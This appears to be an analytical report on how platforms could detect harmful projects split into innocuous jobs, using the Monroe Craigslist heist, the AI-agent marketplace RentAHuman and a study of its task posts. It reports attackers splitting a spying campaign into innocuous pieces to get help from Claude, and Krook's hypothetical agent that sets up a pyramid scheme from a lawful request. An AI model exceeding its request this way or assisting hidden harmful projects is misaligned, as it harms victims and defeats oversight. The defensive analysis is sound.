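# Detecting harmful projects split into small jobs across labor, delivery and payment platforms

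## What a platform sees when a project is split into small jobs

People use online platforms to hire strangers for short jobs, send parcels and pay one another, mostly without meeting. Someone with a harmful project can use these platforms to split it into jobs that each look ordinary, so that nobody doing one job knows the whole project. The *requester* posts a task or places an order, and may be a person, a company or an AI agent (software that acts toward a goal with little supervision). The *worker*, who may be a courier, does the task for pay. The *orchestrator* plans the whole project and hands out its parts. One orchestrator may appear on the platforms as a dozen unrelated requesters. *Cross-requester detection* means finding that tasks under different accounts, or on different platforms, belong to one project.

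### The Monroe robbery

One example from before AI agents is a robbery in Monroe, Washington. On September 30, 2008, a man in work clothes pepper-sprayed a Brinks armored-car guard outside a Bank of America branch, grabbed about $400,000 in cash and ran toward a creek. About a dozen other men stood nearby in similar clothes. They had answered an ad on the classified-ads site Craigslist for what they thought was a city cleanup project, but the city had no such project. According to HeraldNet's *Craigslist ad linked to Brinks heist in Monroe* (2008), the job was to last nine days and pay $28.50 an hour. Applicants had to be in excellent physical condition, bring eye protection, a ventilator mask and a yellow safety vest, and wear a blue long-sleeved shirt.

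Some of these instructions may never have appeared on Craigslist. Kushner (2010) writes in *The All-American Bank Heist* that the instruction to wear a blue shirt came in a follow-up email, which ended, "If a project manager is not there, do not leave." Mike Stevenson, one of the men who turned up, also recalled that the email mentioned the shirt, according to the Associated Press' *Decoys wanted* (2008). Anyone at Craigslist who had read the ad would have found a list of ordinary safety gear for outdoor work.

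By every account the men knew nothing of the robbery, though some felt that something was off. Stevenson's group wondered whether someone was about to shoot paintballs at them, or whether they were on a prank television show. Another decoy, quoted in Schneier's *Bank Robber Hires Accomplices on Craigslist*, thought the contractor had stood them up until he heard the news. The decoys probably didn't help the robber much. Witnesses saw which way he ran, and police told HeraldNet that the waiting men had not diverted them. According to HeraldNet's *Man earns six-year sentence for armored car robbery* (2010), the sentencing judge added a year to the five that prosecutors had recommended, partly because guards might have shot the decoys.

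Police traced the robber, a 28-year-old local man named Anthony Curcio, through a license plate that a homeless man had written down, not through the ad. Three weeks before the robbery, Curcio had gone to the bank to rehearse, lost his nerve and left his disguise and a two-way radio behind a dumpster. The homeless man, Allen Dean, found them and told a city worker. When Curcio drove back for them, Dean wrote down the plate. His 911 call went by mistake to another town's police, according to HeraldNet's *Spittle linked to Monroe heist suspect* (2008), and nobody in Monroe followed up the city worker's report until a patrol sergeant remembered it after the robbery. Detectives then searched old notes and visitor logs to find the city worker, who led them to Dean. The car belonged to Curcio's wife. FBI agents followed Curcio until he threw away a bottle of chewing-tobacco spit, and a laboratory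 matched the DNA in it to a mask the robber had dropped. *Feds charge suspect in armored car heist* (Hefley, 2008) describes the same evidence as the basis of the federal complaint.

The ad did little to help investigators. Two days after the robbery, the FBI was still looking for its source, and investigators later believed that Curcio had posted it over an unsecured wireless connection. Police credited an observant citizen, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Bizarre 'Craigslist' bank heist ends with arrest*.

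Monroe is an easy case for platforms to detect. It involved one ad and one requester, and a single call to city hall would have shown that the cleanup project was invented, without anyone having to link separate ads or accounts. But nothing in the ad's text gave anyone a reason to call. An orchestrator who spreads the work over several ads and accounts is harder to detect, because there may be no single false statement to check.

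### Three levels of checking

A platform can look for trouble at three levels. A *task check* examines the text of one task for forbidden goods, threats or signs of fraud. A *requester check* examines one account's age, the jobs its owner has posted, and any worker complaints or failed payments. A *link check* compares accounts with one another, and is the only level at which cross-requester detection happens.

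Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for a grandmother's eightieth birthday, at a park bandstand at six o'clock on a Saturday. Several relatives divide the arrangements and hire five strangers through five accounts. One stranger photographs the bandstand and the park entrances on Wednesday evening. Another collects forty folding chairs from a rental shop and leaves them in a shed by the park. A courier brings a large box from a bakery at half past five. A fourth stranger stands at the gate and sends a text message when a green car arrives. The fifth, a trumpeter, waits out of sight behind the bandstand until the message comes.

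Each job passes a task check because photography, hauling, delivery, waiting and music are ordinary services on these marketplaces. All five accounts also pass a requester check. Three are new and have no history to raise concerns, and the other two have good ratings from a few years of furniture assembly jobs. But a link check shows that the five jobs clearly belong together. All five involve the same park, four are on the same Saturday afternoon, two accounts share a phone number, and one payment card was used for three of the jobs.

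After linking the tasks, a platform still has to judge the project, and it can get this badly wrong. Photographs of entrances, a stored load, a box, a lookout and a man out of sight look more suspicious together than any of them does alone, but they also fit a birthday party. Someone has to work out what the jobs are for together, probably by asking the requesters.

The example also assumes that one company handles all five jobs. If the relatives had used five companies, each company would have had one job from one account and no related jobs to compare it with.

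### Four kinds of linking evidence

Identity is the most direct kind of evidence. A company that has verified who is behind each account (banks call this KYC, "know your customer") can see when one person is behind several. In the party example, this check would find nothing because the relatives are different people.

*Account linking* means inferring that several accounts have one controller because they share a phone, a device, a payment card or a text template. The inference is often right but sometimes badly wrong, because households share cards, offices share network connections, and thousands of strangers copy the same template for a cleaning job.

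Payments to different workers can link their tasks when the money comes from one source, whether directly or through intermediaries. This link is useful because an orchestrator who wants strangers to work must usually pay them. But a common payer proves little by itself, since an events company also pays many strangers.

The last of the four kinds is a combination of goods, places or times. It requires no shared phone or card, so it can connect jobs whose requesters have nothing else in common. It is also the only kind that hints at what the project is for. But it produces the most coincidences, since hundreds of unrelated errands will go to a stadium on the day of a match.

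No one type of company has good evidence of all four kinds. Practice varies from firm to firm, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Evidence | Labor marketplace | Courier firm | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whatever it requires of requesters, which may be only an email address and a phone number | Names and addresses of sender and recipient, as the sender gives them | Often the strongest, since banks must verify their customers |
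| Shared account details | Phone, device, card, wording of tasks and messages | Phone number or business account | Device, card, connected bank accounts |
| Money | Payments that pass through the site | The shipping charge | Payer, payee, amount and time |
| Goods, places, times | Task description, location and deadline | Route, weight, declared contents, time of drop-off | Names of shops, seldom the items |

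In the party example, the payment company would know that one card had paid three strangers in a week, but it would not know about the bandstand. The marketplace would know about both the bandstand and the lookout. A separate courier firm would have a record of a box delivered from a bakery to a park, which would give it no reason to ask questions.

### How to tell whether a check works

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a check flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A *false positive* is a harmless case that a check flags, such as the birthday party.

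A check can have high recall but low precision. If ten harmful projects pass through a platform in a year and a link check flags eight of them, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 392 weddings, house moves, film shoots and parties, its precision is 2%, and staff must review an average of fifty files for each harmful project they find. A stricter rule would flag fewer harmless projects, but it would probably miss more of the harmful ones too.

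How bad this gets depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. If harmful projects become rarer while ordinary activity stays the same, the same check produces about as many false positives but fewer true finds. The base rate of harmful projects split among unwitting workers is probably very low on any ordinary platform. The FBI's spokeswoman in the Monroe case, an agent who had investigated bank robberies for fifteen years, told HeraldNet that she had never heard of such a ploy. This is only one agent's recollection, but it suggests that such projects are rare.

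Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful projects there are. A project that causes its harm quietly, or whose parts nobody ever connects, is not counted as missed, so a platform that has never found a distributed project may have had none or may have missed them all.

### Why AI enters the question

None of this requires AI. Curcio spent nearly a year doing his own planning, according to HeraldNet, and the people behind Russian-directed sabotage in Europe have recruited strangers for small jobs through chat channels. An AI agent can reduce the work of planning and coordination for an orchestrator. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that arranges a holiday. The user states the goal, and the agent breaks it into steps (choose a place, search for a room, book travel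 within the budget) and carries them out. Dividing a harmful goal into small jobs takes the same skill. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), agents can already post jobs directly on the marketplace RentAHuman, where workers cannot tell a human requester from an automated one.

Much like the men in the parking lot, an AI system can be given small jobs without being shown the whole project. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against roughly thirty organizations. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* recounts how the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and split the attack into innocuous pieces.

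The same article describes the problem for fraud teams. A contractor who photographs a building sets off no alert, and neither does a courier who collects a package or a freelancer who registers a company, yet a single AI coordinator may direct all three and pay them from one wallet. The shared wallet is evidence that could link the three jobs, if the company that can see the payments has a reason to look.

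*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper, examines what happens to criminal responsibility when the orchestrator is an AI agent. It begins with three scenarios. In one, a user lawfully asks an agent to "make me lots of money," and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to establish the company and organize its meetings. In another, the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what they wanted. In the third, a user instructs a team of agents that hire workers, and the people and agents in each branch know only their own part of the operation. The body of the paper adds a user who deliberately tricks a model into helping with a crime, and a group of users with no clear leader.

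Krook starts from the English doctrine of the *innocent agent*, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without that person knowing it. The old illustration is a man named Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and not his wife, although she had passed the apple on. The law in such a case treats the planner as the principal offender and not as a mere accessory, a point that 6KBW's *Secondary Parties Crime* states plainly. Krook applies this to a terrorist plot that an agent has divided into five lawful errands, among them renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. A worker who ran one of these errands in ignorance would be an innocent agent. (The Monroe decoys were not quite that, since they carried out no part of the robbery.)

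The doctrine holds responsible whoever further up the chain had the guilty mind. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance to prosecutors, *Secondary Liability*, defines a principal as someone who "performs or causes" the criminal act with the required mental state. An AI agent at the top of the chain has no legal personality and, in law, no mind. Its developer may not have foreseen the crime, and its user may not have intended it. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody can be blamed.

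To measure the gap, Krook sets four parties (user, agent, developer, worker) against five scenarios, which makes twenty combinations. Only the user who sets out to commit a crime is clearly liable. In ten combinations liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable. The count of nine overstates the gap, because five of those are the AI agent, which present law cannot convict in any scenario, even the one where its user is plainly guilty. The gap exists mainly where the agent exceeds a lawful request or the user is anonymous. In those scenarios the worker is nearly the only person a court could convict, and only if the worker knew. The tally is part of a legal argument and doesn't measure how often such crimes happen or whether a platform would detect them.

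Krook's paper relies on outdated law for cases where an agent commits a bigger crime than its user asked for. Citing *Chan Wing-siu*, a case from the 1980s, Krook would hold the user responsible if they had foreseen that crime as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that foresight is now evidence of intent and no longer a substitute for it. Such a user is therefore harder to convict than Krook supposes, which makes the gap a little wider.

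Krook's remedies include strict liability (liability without proof of a guilty mind) for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. This seems hard to justify for workers unless the task itself is suspicious, because the person at the park gate with a phone cannot find out about the other four jobs. Krook also expects that when the user is anonymous, the police will have a strong incentive to hold the workers responsible, since they are the only people anyone can identify. Whether investigators could then identify the orchestrator would depend on the records of accounts, payments and messages that the platforms had kept.

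## RentAHuman: linking task posts on a marketplace open to AI agents

RentAHuman is a website where people, companies and AI agents hire strangers for short jobs in the physical world. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as typical work. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched the site in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). In its first weeks, anyone could download its public task posts without an account, so outsiders could look for links between posts, which usually only a platform's own staff can do.

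### How a requester hires a worker

A person can post a task on RentAHuman through a web form, and software can post one through the site's programming interface (API). AI agents can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces a May 2026 version of the site's documentation for MCP users. Once connected, an agent can search for workers by skill and price, exchange messages with them, post a task and choose among the applicants. A single post can hire up to 500 workers.

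Requesters pay up front, and the site holds the money in escrow until the job is finished. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the requester approves it and releases the pay. Most requesters pay by card through the payment processor Stripe, although "enterprise" accounts pay only after completion. A requester who is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the programming interface, also lists payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the US dollar. Because the money passes through the site, RentAHuman and Stripe should together be able to see when one card pays for jobs under several accounts.

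### Whom the checks cover

RentAHuman's count of registered workers grew very fast at first but has nearly stopped growing since the summer. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 workers in its earliest days, when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. The claim rose to 539,000 about two weeks after launch and to 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). On December 3, 2026, the site's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. A profile shows only that somebody once signed up.

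The identity checks that RentAHuman advertises apply mainly to workers. Its homepage tells requesters to look at a worker's "profile verification" before choosing someone, but offers workers no similar assurance about requesters. An agent can register with a name and an email address and receive working credentials immediately, "no Google OAuth or human operator needed," according to the documentation on Pkg Stats. The agent's owner can choose instead to link it to a human operator's account with a pairing code. The site asks for verification before it issues additional API keys (the passwords that programs use) and limits each account to ten active keys.

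Each MCP installation also has a cryptographic key, from which the site derives the agent's ID. Only someone with the key can post under that ID, which protects requesters from impostors and shows that two posts under one ID came from the same keyholder, though not who that keyholder is. One installation can also hold several identities, each with its own key, so two IDs may belong to one requester.

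A lawyer in Iran, writing in JURIST, signed up for RentAHuman to see it as a worker would and learned during registration that its paid tasks were not available in Iran. The lawyer suspects a blanket country filter, stricter than sanctions law requires. The site can thus reject workers over their nationality before they see any jobs, while an agent needs little more than an email address to hire. The requester's payment card is probably the best evidence of identity available, because a bank has usually verified the cardholder.

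### What two researchers found in 303 posts

On February 20, 2026, the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded every task post then public on the site. They describe the results in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. There were 303 posts, the oldest from February 5, and more than half dated from the launch week. The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" (the site's word for paid tasks). The 303 posts offered exactly 12,049 openings in total, so the site was apparently counting each opening as a task.

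The site's server gives every requester an ID whose prefix depends on the login method, so Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each task was posted. Of the 303 posts, 204 came from people using the website, 52 came through the programming interface under 18 keys, and 47 came through MCP under 10 identities. The two programmatic channels account for 99 posts, or 32.7%. They call this a lower bound on programmatic posting, since software can also operate a web browser. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, because a person with a simple script would also use the programming interface. The site's own requester label did not help tell agents from people, since it read "human" on 300 of the posts, including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

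Each researcher then read all 303 posts without seeing the other's answers and marked each one as security-relevant or not. They discussed the 24 posts they disagreed on and marked a post as harmless if they still could not agree. Then they sorted the security-relevant posts into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
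| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with up to 500 openings |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under someone else's profile |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passcodes |

The median of $25 per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar give for abusive work in their abstract is the median for all posts on the site, including harmless ones, after they removed two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Abusive work mostly paid less. Four of the six classes of abuse, which hold 30 of the 35 posts in the table, had medians of $13 or less.

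The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first round of labeling. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa is too high for 24 disagreements, which leave the researchers agreeing on 279 of 303 posts, or 92.1%. If each researcher marked about a sixth of the posts as security-relevant, they would agree on about 72% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.7. Even if each had marked half of the posts, kappa would be below 0.85. A kappa of 0.7 is still fairly good, but the labels are less reliable than they appear in the paper.

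A bigger difficulty with the reconnaissance class is that most of its 12 posts would look harmless to most readers, and may well have been. An automated system called GroundAssist posted seven of them, which asked workers to phone a public library and report its opening hours. A company that maintains a directory of libraries would want those calls. Another post was for a photograph of a glacier with its GPS position, and another was for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. One post was more worrying because it asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

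The researchers included the milder tasks because somebody could use the same kind of request to scout a target. The concern is reasonable, but it means the label "abuse" covers both tasks that are wrong in themselves, such as creating a hundred accounts under shared passwords, and tasks that would be wrong only as part of a larger harmful project. Someone reading one post at a time can recognize the bulk accounts but cannot tell whether the library calls belong to such a project.

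### Four signals that link posts

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for patterns in timing, titles, display names and web addresses, mainly to show that software had written many of the posts. The same patterns can also link accounts, although the study did not test how well.

Timing was the simplest measure. The researchers measured the gaps between consecutive posts in each channel. In the programmatic channels, 41.8% of the gaps were under a minute, compared with 16.7% on the website. The median gap was four minutes in the programmatic channels and about 34 minutes on the website. The most active MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and an API account posted nine with a median gap of 43 seconds. A person typing each task by hand could hardly keep up that pace, though someone with a spreadsheet and a short script could.

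These account-level figures link posts that already share an ID. Timing could also link separate accounts if several of them repeatedly posted within seconds of one another. The researchers did not test this, and the strength of such evidence would depend on how busy the site is. Two posts ten seconds apart are noticeable when a web post arrives every half hour or so, but on a marketplace with thousands of posts a day, nearly every post appears within seconds of one from an unrelated account.

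The researchers compared titles using Python's standard text-comparison tool. It finds the stretches of text two titles share, doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total number of characters in both titles. Two titles of 40 characters each, with 30 characters in common, score 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. The researchers grouped titles that scored above 0.7 and found 55 clusters of near-duplicates. Varying the threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 did not change their conclusions.

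Similar titles can in principle link separate accounts, but Mehta and Deshkumar give no example of two accounts linked this way. They mention "cross-account template reuse" in their list of contributions, but every programmatic cluster they describe came from a single account or key. For instance, one account repeated variants of a software job, and individual keys repeated phone calls or photo requests.

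Clustering posts by similar titles also works poorly for a project split into different jobs, because it finds requesters who want the same thing done many times. In the birthday party example, the relatives wanted five different things. A post about photographing a bandstand and one about collecting forty chairs share hardly any wording, so this method would never put them in the same cluster.

The account with 20 posts used the display names "User," "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" under a single account ID. A worker who saw only the names might have assumed there were three requesters. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the requester changed names to make the posts harder to connect. This is possible, but "User" and "Claude" also look like names that software fills in by default. A second account also used "User," but such a common name is weak evidence that the two accounts are linked. An unusual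 name shared by two IDs would be stronger evidence.

Web addresses were the most promising signal for linking separate accounts. Thirty-three posts contained addresses outside the site, 13 of them programmatic. Some were callback addresses, where workers were supposed to send results for the requester's software to collect. An orchestrator who hires through several accounts needs the results in one place, so finding the same full callback address in posts from two accounts would be strong evidence that the same orchestrator controls both.

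GroundAssist comes closest to an actual example. The researchers attribute its posts to one system that used two API keys. To an outsider, this looks like a link between two requesters. But RentAHuman lets one account hold several keys, so its staff may have seen only a single account.

Some of GroundAssist's callback addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which on every computer means "this same machine," so they would not have helped link posts. A worker who opened one would have reached their own computer instead of the requester's. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably treat this as a sign of automation, since a person would probably have noticed the mistake. It also casts doubt on their description of GroundAssist as a closed loop, because results sent to such an address would never have arrived. Other posts used temporary addresses from the web company Cloudflare. The full address could link two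 posts, but the Cloudflare part alone could not, since many unrelated people use the service.

| Signal | Within one account | Between separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seconds apart | Shows probable automation | Possible on a quiet site, weak on a busy one; not tested |
| Titles more than 0.7 similar | Shows repeated use of a template | Possible, but strangers also copy templates; no example given |
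| Changing display names | The fixed ID connects the names | Weak unless an unusual name recurs |
| Callback address | Shows where results go | Strong if the full, specific address recurs |

RentAHuman's staff have better evidence for linking posts, including email addresses, payment cards, login records and private messages, none of which the researchers could see. The staff could also compare places and times, which the study did not try. Only 14 posts, apparently out of the 168 still open, required someone to be physically present. One employee could have read all 14 in a few minutes and noticed if two concerned the same building.

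### The seven screening rules

After labeling the posts, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to see whether basic screening would have caught the abuse. Five looked for wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting around login codes, keeping an impersonation confidential, or following social media accounts for pay. Together, these five flagged 20 posts, counting a post twice if it matched two rules. Another rule flagged 18 posts that moved contact or payment off the site. The last flagged 35 posts that offered many openings at low pay.

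Together, the rules flagged 52 different posts. The researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless, a precision of 98%. They also report that every post they had labeled abusive matched at least one rule, so recall on this sample was 100%. Because the screening takes only seven lines, a platform that got these results would have little reason not to use it.

But the researchers tested the rules on the same 303 posts from which they had learned what abuse looked like. They argue that the test wasn't circular because they finished labeling the posts before they wrote the rules. That kept the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still influence the rules, since anyone who has just read eight posts about bulk account creation knows which words to search for. A fair test would use posts the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules, such as posts from March.

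The rules flagged two posts that one researcher had considered borderline, and the two researchers then reviewed them again and labeled both abusive. They may have been right, but they knew that the rules had flagged the posts. If they had labeled both harmless, there would have been three false positives and a precision of 94%. The researchers also did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives.

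The count of 51 abusive posts is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The six classes add up to only 35 posts, and may contain only 33 different ones, since the researchers put two posts in two classes each. The rule about many openings at low pay supposedly caught 34 abusive posts, but it could have caught at most 30 of the posts in the table, because the impersonation and login-code posts offered only one opening each. Either the researchers left about 16 abusive posts out of their classes, or they counted some harmless posts as abusive when they scored the rules. If only 35 of the 52 flagged posts were abusive, precision falls to 67%.

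No rule targets reconnaissance, the largest class. A request to phone a library, for example, contains no suspicious words. If the rules did catch all 12 reconnaissance posts, they must have detected some other feature, such as contact outside the site, but the paper does not identify which.

The abuse was also very crude. Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign of moderation, and requesters openly asked for a hundred accounts because nothing stopped them. The researchers describe their screening rules as a minimum and say a sophisticated requester could evade them. Screening would still be worthwhile because it removes careless requesters with little effort, but its success against them is weak evidence that it would catch careful ones. Abuse was also unusually common in this sample (17% of posts by their count), and precision would fall on a platform where abuse was rarer.

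Most importantly for distributed projects, all seven rules check individual tasks rather than links between them. JURIST describes a case in which someone asks an AI agent to find out everything it can about a particular person's daily routine, and the agent hires strangers to make small observations at different addresses. Nobody follows anyone and each request looks ordinary, so none of the seven rules would catch this. If one account posted all the errands, its ID would connect them, but staff would still have to notice that they concerned the same person. If several accounts posted them, the site would need a shared callback address, a shared card or some similar link before it had reason to read them together.

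### How much hiring takes place

The posts are evidence of what requesters wanted, but most requesters seem not to have got it. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 posts were filled or partly filled, but this cannot be right, because 168 were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50. The figure 295 appears to be the number of openings filled, out of 12,049, which is 2.4%. The paper's breakdown by channel gives an even lower rate, 0.8%. The paper also gives two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000, either of which means at least a hundred applications for every opening filled.

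Even the posts marked "completed" are doubtful, since 35 of the 37 showed no worker hired. One researcher tried a job by following an Instagram page as instructed and sending a screenshot with the application, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that many requesters collect the work at the application stage and then close the post, though a single trial cannot show how common this is.

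The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of WIRED offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Another job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, fell through after he had taken a cab to the pickup point. After two days Rogers had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

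According to a summary by Artificial Studio (2026), an AI company, the German weekly *Die Zeit* looked into some transactions attributed to the site and found that no AI agent had contacted the people involved. The transactions had taken place through direct messages on X. When the newspaper wrote to one supposed AI requester through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week, and their content suggested a person was involved.

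Other accounts also suggest that people were behind many of the "AI" requests. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of the posts, and that some nonsensical ones are probably meant to feed the hype. In March, content creator Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman, though Futurism reports that the job was not strictly automated. When Alvarez complained of not being paid, the bot's handlers replied that they had sent the $270 and blamed any problem on a site that "barely works for human users."

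In his profile on startup investor Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions, not payments for individual tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how many jobs people completed.

RentAHuman has too few completed jobs to provide good evidence about recall. Nobody has reported a harmful project that an orchestrator split among its workers, but there may have been too little activity for one to occur. A busier marketplace with equally loose checks could have a very different record.

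### Changes since February 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the study, so it is unknown whether the share of abusive posts has changed. Mehta and Deshkumar recommended limits on how fast a requester can post, human approval for risky tasks, accurate labels for automated requesters and rules to stop requesters from closing a task without paying. By July, API Evangelist listed nine rate limits and a set of spending controls for agents. Rate limits can slow a burst of posts, while spending controls mainly protect an agent's owner from a large bill.

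Labeling still seems to depend on the requester's honesty. In the documentation examples on Pkg Stats, the agent fills in its own type when it posts a task. Neither that documentation nor the December homepage mentions screening of posts.

One developer has since described a suspicious approach connected with the site. In Steiner's account, *The Rise of Criminal Bounties on Emerging Hiring Platforms*, the offer looked like a normal engineering job, but its real aim was to get the developer to run a stranger's code on their own computer. Steiner believes organized criminals are behind a growing number of such posts. This is a single self-published account, and the worker in it was the target rather than an unwitting helper. Checking the requester might still have helped, since the job description looked normal.

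Other marketplaces for AI agents make similar choices. Human Pages, whose documentation appears on the software-security site Socket, activates an agent as soon as it registers and allows it 15 jobs a day. The agent's owner can earn a trust badge by verifying a social media account or payment method, but agents without the badge have the same access. The daily cap would restrain someone trying to order hundreds of fake accounts, but not someone arranging the birthday party, which needed only five jobs.

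## Identity checks on people who post tasks

Older labor marketplaces collect more information than RentAHuman does, but mostly from workers. Requesters, whom these companies call clients, customers or posters, can often hire someone without showing an identity document.

### What four platforms ask for

Upwork and Fiverr are marketplaces for freelance work, most of it done online. Taskrabbit and Airtasker arrange local jobs such as furniture assembly. The table shows what each company asks for around the time of a first job. A dash means only that the company's published description of its checks does not mention the item. Requesters on every platform need some way to pay.

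| Platform and role | Identity document | Payment details | Phone | Business details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork requester | If Upwork asks | — | If Upwork asks | — |
| Upwork worker | If Upwork asks, or by choice | Name on payout method must match ID | Code by text or call | Name on tax forms must match ID |
| Fiverr requester | — | — | Before the first message, after sign-up by email | — |
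| Fiverr worker | ID or business check | — | Yes | Yes, if Fiverr is part of their main job |
| Taskrabbit requester | — | Yes | Contact details | Legal name |
| Taskrabbit worker | Identity check, with photo ID if details don't match | Vetting by the payment provider | Contact details | Legal name |
| Airtasker requester | — | Card or similar, on accepting an offer | For some features | — |
| Airtasker worker | Government ID in the US, or if the payment provider asks | Bank account | For some features | — |

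Upwork has the fullest check on requesters but does not apply it to everyone. It emails requesters it wants to verify and may ask for one or more of a government ID, a selfie or video call, a phone number, and proof of location. The requester then has seven days before Upwork may put the account on hold, which is longer than many small jobs take. According to its transparency report for 2025 (Upwork, 2026), requesters it considers high-risk must now pass extra verification before they can contact workers. For workers, Upwork compares the name on the ID with the names on the tax forms and the payout method, which ties the ID to a bank account.

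On Fiverr, a new requester who signs up by email has to verify a phone number before messaging anyone, according to Fiverr's *Phone verification*. Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* lists three steps for new workers: a phone check, questions about their business, and an ID or business check.

Taskrabbit checks every worker's identity, according to its *Identity Verification Process*, and may also look for a criminal record. Requesters agree in Taskrabbit's terms of service (2024) to use their legal names and give contact details. They also supply a payment method, while workers must pass the payment provider's vetting, according to Taskrabbit's *Fees, Payments, and Cancellation Supplemental Terms*.

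Airtasker advertises that signing up takes 90 seconds with an email address or a Facebook or Google account. Airtasker's *Posters Community Guidelines* require requesters to use the name on their identity documents and a clear photograph of their face, but this rule does not show that anyone checked the documents. Members in the United States can verify their identity with a government ID, a process that Airtasker's *How do I verify my identity* links to tax reporting. The payment company Stripe may also withhold a worker's pay until the worker proves their identity. The worker can keep doing tasks in the meantime, according to Airtasker's *Why do I need to provide ID to receive payment*, so the check may come after the job.

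Platforms have sensible reasons to check workers more closely than requesters. Workers enter people's homes and receive money, which triggers tax rules and payment companies' know-your-customer (KYC) duties. A requester who pays in advance looks like a much smaller risk to everyone involved.

Checks also drive away business. Airtasker's *Implementing a reporting regime for sharing economy platform providers* (2023), a submission to the Australian Treasury dated August 2021, argues that any extra question at registration makes a requester less likely to post a job. The median worker on the site had earned only $347 in the previous year, so even a little paperwork would put people off. Airtasker was arguing against a burden on itself and did not estimate how many jobs an extra question would lose. But extra questions very likely do deter some requesters, and if only one platform adds checks,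 it may lose requesters to its competitors.

### Which tasks the rules forbid

Airtasker forbids illegal tasks, escort services, advertising and anything involving alcohol. Taskrabbit also excludes alcohol and controlled substances, and its *Community Standards Policy* bans requests that create an unreasonable risk to others. Taskrabbit's *What is a Prohibited Task, and why is it important?* has a separate list for the company's delivery service, which excludes items over 300 pounds, such as pianos and hot tubs. These rules mostly protect workers from danger and the company from legal trouble.

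Sites for small online tasks have had more trouble with fraud, and their lists of banned tasks are more specific. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known of these sites, shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its *Acceptable Use Policy* banned tasks that collected workers' email addresses, required registration at another website or asked for fake reviews. Toloka, where people label data for AI developers, has similar bans and also bans fake tasks meant for money laundering and any work for military use. Its staff also check every new project before workers see it, according to Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks*.

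Rules like these would have blocked much of the crude abuse on RentAHuman, such as paid follows and referral sign-ups. But even a moderator who read every post before it was published would probably approve the birthday party jobs.

A few rules apply to the requester rather than the task, and these matter more when a project is divided. Mechanical Turk did not let requesters post for a third party without its consent. Airtasker allows one account per person and removes duplicates. Taskrabbit forbids suspended users from returning under another name, even on someone else's behalf. Companies can enforce such rules only by linking accounts, and none of the rules would stop several accomplices from opening one account each.

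### What platforms publish about enforcement

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

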